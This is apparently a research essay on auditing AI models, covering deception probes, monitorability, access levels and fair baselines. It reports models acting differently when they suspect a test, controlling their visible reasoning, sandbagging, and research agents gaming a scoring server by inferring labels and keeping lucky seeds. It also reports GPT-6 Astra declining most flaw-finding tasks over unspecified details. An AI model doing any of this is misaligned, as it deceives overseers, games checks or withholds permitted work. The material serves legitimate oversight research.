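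Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test, and observing their behaviour isn't enough to tell which.

Reading activations would not automatically settle this either. A deception probe trained on test scenarios may learn to detect the model's suspicion that it is being tested instead of its deception. It would then miss a lie told in real use, when the model doesn't suspect a test. The probe's threshold has the same problem, because the honest answers used to set it may also come from a model that suspects a test.

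Other evidence about frontier models is getting weaker. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) examined how systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's tests indicated that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. These trends make activations more valuable to auditors, even though the tools for reading them are immature.

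### The case for letting auditors look inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and good answers to those inputs are weak evidence of how the model will respond to others. White-box access allows a more direct search for failures, and further training can reveal suppressed abilities, as it did with Cedar in the sandbagging game.

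A black-box auditor can also test the model only in combination with its safeguards. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from the probe and classifier that monitor it. The difference matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief would get the model without those safeguards.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the auditor can easily repeat them, and the access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be too low for some purposes. Black-box tests are well suited to checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but much less suited to ruling out a goal that the chatbot has reason to hide. According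 to AuditBench, however, an auditor with more access doesn't necessarily find more.

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. They can't recall stolen weights, and a thief could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even without the weights, activations can reveal trade secrets such as the number and size of a model's layers. Knowing how a defence works can also help people defeat it. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which attackers with this knowledge got past most existing guardrails. Kramár and colleagues' own methods did little to reduce such attacks.

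Much of this applies to handing over files, but not to all white-box testing. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run their tools through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's computers. Auditors would still learn some trade secrets, which confidentiality agreements are meant to protect. But if the developer chooses which tools auditors may run, it also limits which flaws they can find.

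### What outsiders get in 2026

AISI says it has "priority access to top models", and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment.

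Evaluators can have early access to a model without access to its internals. AISI's investigation of the July incident relied on Mythos 5's behaviour and reasoning in simulated replications. This method uses more than an ordinary customer would see, but it doesn't require activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical for third-party evaluations.

How much this matters depends on the claim outsiders want to check. They can test a production probe without seeing it, because a successful attack produces a dangerous answer that they can read. But to check a claim that Mythos 5 knew it was doing something wrong, they would need its activations, the tool that interpreted them, and enough examples to see how often the tool is mistaken. Even if the developer is honest, it can currently make that kind of claim with little risk of contradiction.

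The law has begun to require outside testing, but requiring a company to hire an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may see. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including source code, to run its own evaluations. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. In the United States, Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors could rely mostly on documents and interviews to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but they would need access to the model to check whether it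 has a hidden goal.

### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers without access to a closed model can run any white-box method on an open-weight one. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones and also differ from them in other ways, and some results carry over to closed models much better than others.

The basic probing method transfers well between language models and takes little compute on any of them, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could demonstrate this with Gemma instead of Claude.

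Rankings of methods are less dependable. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes performed very well on public datasets whose training, test and deployment examples were of the same kind. But in their Gemini tests, which included much longer prompts than those in training, an attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks in long prompts. An outside researcher who had only the public datasets could reasonably have recommended an attention probe. The problem came from the data, so testing on a newer or larger open-weight model would not have revealed it. Testing on realistic long prompts would have revealed it, and a developer could help with this by describing the traffic it has to handle, without releasing any weights.

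Error rates and thresholds transfer worst between models. The Apollo probe's threshold was wrong even for models that other researchers had trained to lie, so there is little reason to expect a threshold from one company's model to suit another's. A team with access to a closed model can reset the threshold using that model's own honest answers, but an outside auditor can't do this without the model's activations.

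A lag of months matters most for properties that change quickly. The share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice rose from 32% to 43% between two Claude models released in 2026. A deception probe that works on an open-weight model might fail on a newer closed model just because the newer one is more aware of being tested. Flaws also depend on how a company trains its models, so an open-weight model from another company may lack the flaw an auditor needs to study. The behaviour in the July incident is a partial exception, since Järviniemi and colleagues found it in models from several providers.

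A failure on an open-weight model is also useful evidence if researchers know why the method failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did worst on the smallest models in some tests, so a poor result on a small model may disappear at a larger scale. A probe that fails because its labels are wrong will have the same problem on a frontier model, where better labels are even harder to get.

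## What would a fair comparison look like?

In an invented example, a warehouse robot must carry boxes without hitting the shelves. Researchers give a shield an exact model of the robot, and the robot has no collisions. An ordinary learning agent without a model collides in 12% of its runs. The shield seems to prevent collisions in 12 of every 100 runs.

In a further test, a shield that has to learn its model from recorded driving collides in 9% of runs, so it keeps only 3 points of the 12-point reduction in collisions achieved with the exact model. In another, a simple planner tries out routes in the exact model and picks the quickest safe one. It has no collisions, the same as the shield with the exact model. When an exact model is available, the shield therefore adds no safety beyond what the planner provides in this test.

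| | With the exact model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | 0% | 9% (learned model) |
| Alternative | 0% (simple planner) | 12% (learning agent) |

The shield may not account for even the 3-point gap. It learned its model from recordings, so a fair comparison would give the learning agent the same recordings and also test the planner with the learned model. If the planner also collided in 9% of runs, the shield would again add nothing. The gap could also be due to chance. With 200 runs per method, 3 points is about one standard error (the typical size of a random difference), and with 1,000 runs it is about two.

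*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* has part of this design, since it tests both a valid filter and an approximate one. But it lacks a planner baseline, because it compares against only a constrained learner and an ordinary one, neither of which simulates its actions in advance. *FAITH* (2026) compares its learned filter with an analytical one and reports that the learned filter comes close. The gap between the two filters indicates how much the missing knowledge matters.

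### List what each method received

Readers can make such a table only if researchers report everything that went into each method. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could read the weights of small neural networks and tell what the networks did. Critics objected that the report mixed two conditions: reading raw weights without tools, and analysing a larger model by writing and running code.

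Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the conditions separately. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra couldn't guess the relationship from medical knowledge.

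| What Astra received | Size of the networks | Planted relationships recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 353 weights | 12 of 12 |
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 |
| A calculator loaded with the weights | 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 |
| A calculator that returned only predictions | 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 |

The auditor's ability to compute affected the results, but access to the weights did not. This may not carry over to language models, because the networks tested had at most 20 inputs. An auditor could map their behaviour with queries, which nobody can do for a system that accepts almost any text.

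The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the system instruction was only "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a flaw, often because the task left something undefined. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make a defensible choice and continue, it declined none of 24. Every method has to get the same instruction, as with the hint about laps in Boat Race.

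### Equal knowledge and equal effort

*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives each baseline safety filter the same type of world model and a safety function, both learned from the same recordings of successes and failures. Differences between the filters are therefore unlikely to come from one having seen better data.

Baselines also need as much work as the new method. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) put that work into a baseline for model diffing, the search for differences in behaviour between two models, such as an old and a new version. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, they collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In their improved baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences. The language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter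 answers".

The rival method passes the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model's answers. Kempf and colleagues improved this method too, by including the user's prompt with each answer. They also increased the number of hypotheses it produced from 10 to 40, to bring it closer to the baseline's number, and rewrote them in the same style. The judge, another language model, received the answers in random order and wasn't told which model a hypothesis referred to.

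They scored each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy, a, is how often the hypothesis then names the right model. Earlier work had used a single score equivalent to

f·(2a − 1).

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Separate scores for how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right when it does show the difference.

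The autoencoder method and the baseline produced hypotheses with similar accuracy and frequency, and another group of language models rated them about equally interesting. The baseline's descriptions were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline reported that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the baseline detected that a model trained on risky financial advice also gave shorter answers (68 tokens on average, down from 496).

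This is good evidence that a sparse autoencoder isn't needed to compare texts, but weak evidence about access to internals. The autoencoder read the activations of the third model, so neither method used the internals of the models being compared. Both methods also missed a trained assumption that the user is a woman, which never appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues think an auditor with internal access could plausibly have found it.

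Sometimes the effort put into different methods is too unequal to rank them fairly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses four methods to find training data with unexpected effects. One method searches thousands of datasets, while another produces a single dataset for each behaviour. The researchers had also tuned some methods more than others, so they pooled the results and left a comparison with equal budgets to future work.

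### Making the knowledge worse in steps

A comparison between an exact model and a learned one has only two points. Researchers can learn more by making the exact model gradually worse and plotting the results, which gives a degradation curve. In the warehouse example, they might give the shield a braking rate that is wrong by a known amount:

| Error in the braking rate | Shield | Learning agent without a model |
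|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |

The curves cross at an error of about 24% in the braking rate, so an engineer who can measure it to within 10% should use the shield, but one who might be wrong by 30% should not. Testing a shield whose model is copied from the test environment gives only the first row, where the error is zero.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, plotted such curves for a filter that keeps an aircraft away from a pursuer. A neural network learns from which states the pursuer could force a collision. Its errors can make a dangerous state look safe, so ConDR adds a margin, ε, during training that pushes the errors towards caution. Givens and colleagues proved that a network that fully satisfies this margin remains safe if the dynamics are wrong by up to ε. (The proof measures the error in a quantity that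 combines the dynamics with the slope of the network's output.)

To test this, they made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the other aircraft slower by the same fraction, without changing the speeds the filter assumed. They trained versions with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each version's collision rate stayed the same until M roughly equaled its margin, and then rose. But larger margins made the filter's danger zone match the true one less closely.

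Any filter can avoid more collisions by intervening sooner, so Givens and colleagues also made the baselines more cautious. When the filters had the correct speeds, ConDR had no collisions in the simplest aircraft task against a pursuer that always turned towards its target. The baselines could match this only by intervening 60% to 80% more often. This is a much stronger result than beating them at their default settings. But Givens and colleagues ran this check only with the correct speeds, so it doesn't show how more cautious baselines would perform with incorrect speeds.

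For auditing tools, the steps on the curve can be levels of access, starting with a chat window, then control of the exact text, then activations and a copy of the original model. Szablewski and colleagues measured two points on such a curve. They first matched the strength of the planted behaviours, then ran the logit lens with and without the original model.

### Choosing settings without the hidden answers

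Research on domain generalisation aims to train a model on some kinds of data so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as training it on photographs so that it can recognise cartoons. Many papers didn't explain how they had tuned their settings, so they might have used the test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a benchmark called DomainBed to find out how much this mattered.

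The study compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and trained 45,900 networks in all. One dataset contains coloured digits, and the link between colour and the correct answer changes in the test data. The table compares ordinary training with IRM, an algorithm designed to ignore such unstable links.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
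|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

If researchers tuned IRM on the test domain but not the method it is compared with, IRM would appear 18.2 points better. If they tuned both there, its lead would be 11.7 points, and if they tuned neither there, it would be 0.2 points behind. Equal access to the test domain therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison, because some methods gain more from it than others. One reason, according to *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), is that algorithms with more settings have more freedom to fit the test data.

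Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point, averaged over all seven datasets, whichever way they chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, probably because it used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. They note that rival methods might improve with the same changes. They recommend that every method include a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers clearly label any result tuned on the test domain.

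Hidden answers can also enter indirectly, through the choice of settings. Some developers say their methods work without knowing which subgroup each example belongs to, but they choose the settings that do best on the worst-off subgroup. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that this counts as tuning on hidden answers, because it uses the subgroup labels.

In AI safety, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured the effect of peeking. It studies how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model's labels to train a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

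(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

If these three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the strong model recovers half the gap. With long training, it starts to copy the weak model's mistakes, so stopping early helps. On standard language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels gave a score 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the gain was about 5 points. The researchers called using the true labels this way "cheating" and did it only to diagnose the problem, since somebody with the true labels wouldn't need weak supervision.

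*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) trains probes for uncertainty without any suitable hard examples for tuning. As a substitute, it picks the settings under which the probe's predictions vary most on easy examples, and reports that this variation correlates well with performance. A user can apply this rule without labeled hard examples, though someone still needs them to check the correlation.

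A dataset's composition can also reveal part of the answer, because researchers who balance it so that half the answers are correct must already know which ones are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that learn to recognise true answers with no labels, or with labels only for easy questions. All the existing methods it tested did significantly worse on datasets with realistic difficulties, such as training sets in which most examples were correct.

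Hiding the labels doesn't help much if a method can be scored repeatedly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. They removed every true label from the agents' computers, and a remote server returned only a score. But an agent that changes one prediction and sees the score rise has learned one label. The agents also exploited the score by trying different random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

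The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on the main task, compared with 23% for the best existing method. The effort was far from equal, because the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the existing method. New datasets provided a better check. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked only on mathematics. The researchers tried a third idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained only half a point, which could be noise. Anthropic (2026) used a similar check in August. Its agents tuned methods on several safety benchmarks, and researchers then tested the best method on a benchmark they had held back.

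### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Keeping the answers from the auditor takes more than leaving them out of the prompt. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, then made three flawed copies of each, 24 in all. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, so that a risk of 50% became 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial.

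GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and could see only their predictions. Liu and Yang gave the models random names and set the judging rules and the answer key before the first run. While checking the set-up, they found that error messages from Astra's calculator would have exposed the code that added the flaws, and they fixed this. They also saved every calculation for later inspection and found no attempt to look inside the tool in these runs.

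Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective result is 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failed reports described something that was present in the model but small, and 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find. In successful runs, Astra almost always listed the planted flaw first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on the sound models, so a user couldn't treat the first item as proof of a serious flaw.

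An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. Liu and Yang write that the comparison with Astra "is not even". They wrote the script knowing the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it use the same measures as the judging program. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. However, Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind.

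Only Astra was blinded, since the same two researchers planted the flaws, wrote the script and set the judging rules. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game was stricter, because separate teams built and audited the models. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Kempf adapted the autoencoder method and designed the evaluation, while Schrodi built the language-model baseline. Any bias from this arrangement would more likely have favoured the autoencoder, which makes the baseline's good result more convincing.

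Tests that aren't blind can explain why an auditing technique works or fails. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* examined eight techniques with the objective known, after the four teams had finished the 2025 game with the reward-pleasing model. But AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap is a reason not to use such tests to predict how a blind auditor would do.

### Matching the intended user

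Giving every method the same knowledge can be the wrong standard. A manufacturer that has measured its robot arm for years has a good model of it, and would learn little about its own factory from a test that leaves the model out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise a similar doubt about their own field, since anyone who needs to classify cartoons could collect and label some. They consider prior knowledge off-limits for artificial datasets, where researchers know exactly what will change, but sensible for data from natural sources.

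A test should give each method the knowledge its intended user will have, and the baseline should get the same knowledge as the new method. In the warehouse example, a manufacturer with an exact model should compare the shield's 0% with the planner's 0%, and a buyer without one should compare the shield's 9% with the planner's 12%. Neither should compare the shield's 0% with the planner's 12%, because anyone who can give the exact model to a shield can also give it to a planner.

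| Intended user | What the user has | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Measured dynamics with a known error | Shield and planner, both with a model that is wrong by that amount |
| Developer auditing its own language model | Weights, training data and earlier versions | White-box tools and a search of the training data |
| Outside auditor with control of the exact text | Inputs and outputs | Text completion, prefilling and plain chat |

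A fair comparison would also count the effort of obtaining the knowledge, since an engineer could spend a month measuring a robot for the shield or collecting more training data for the learning agent. Researchers should name the intended user before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever user makes their method look best.
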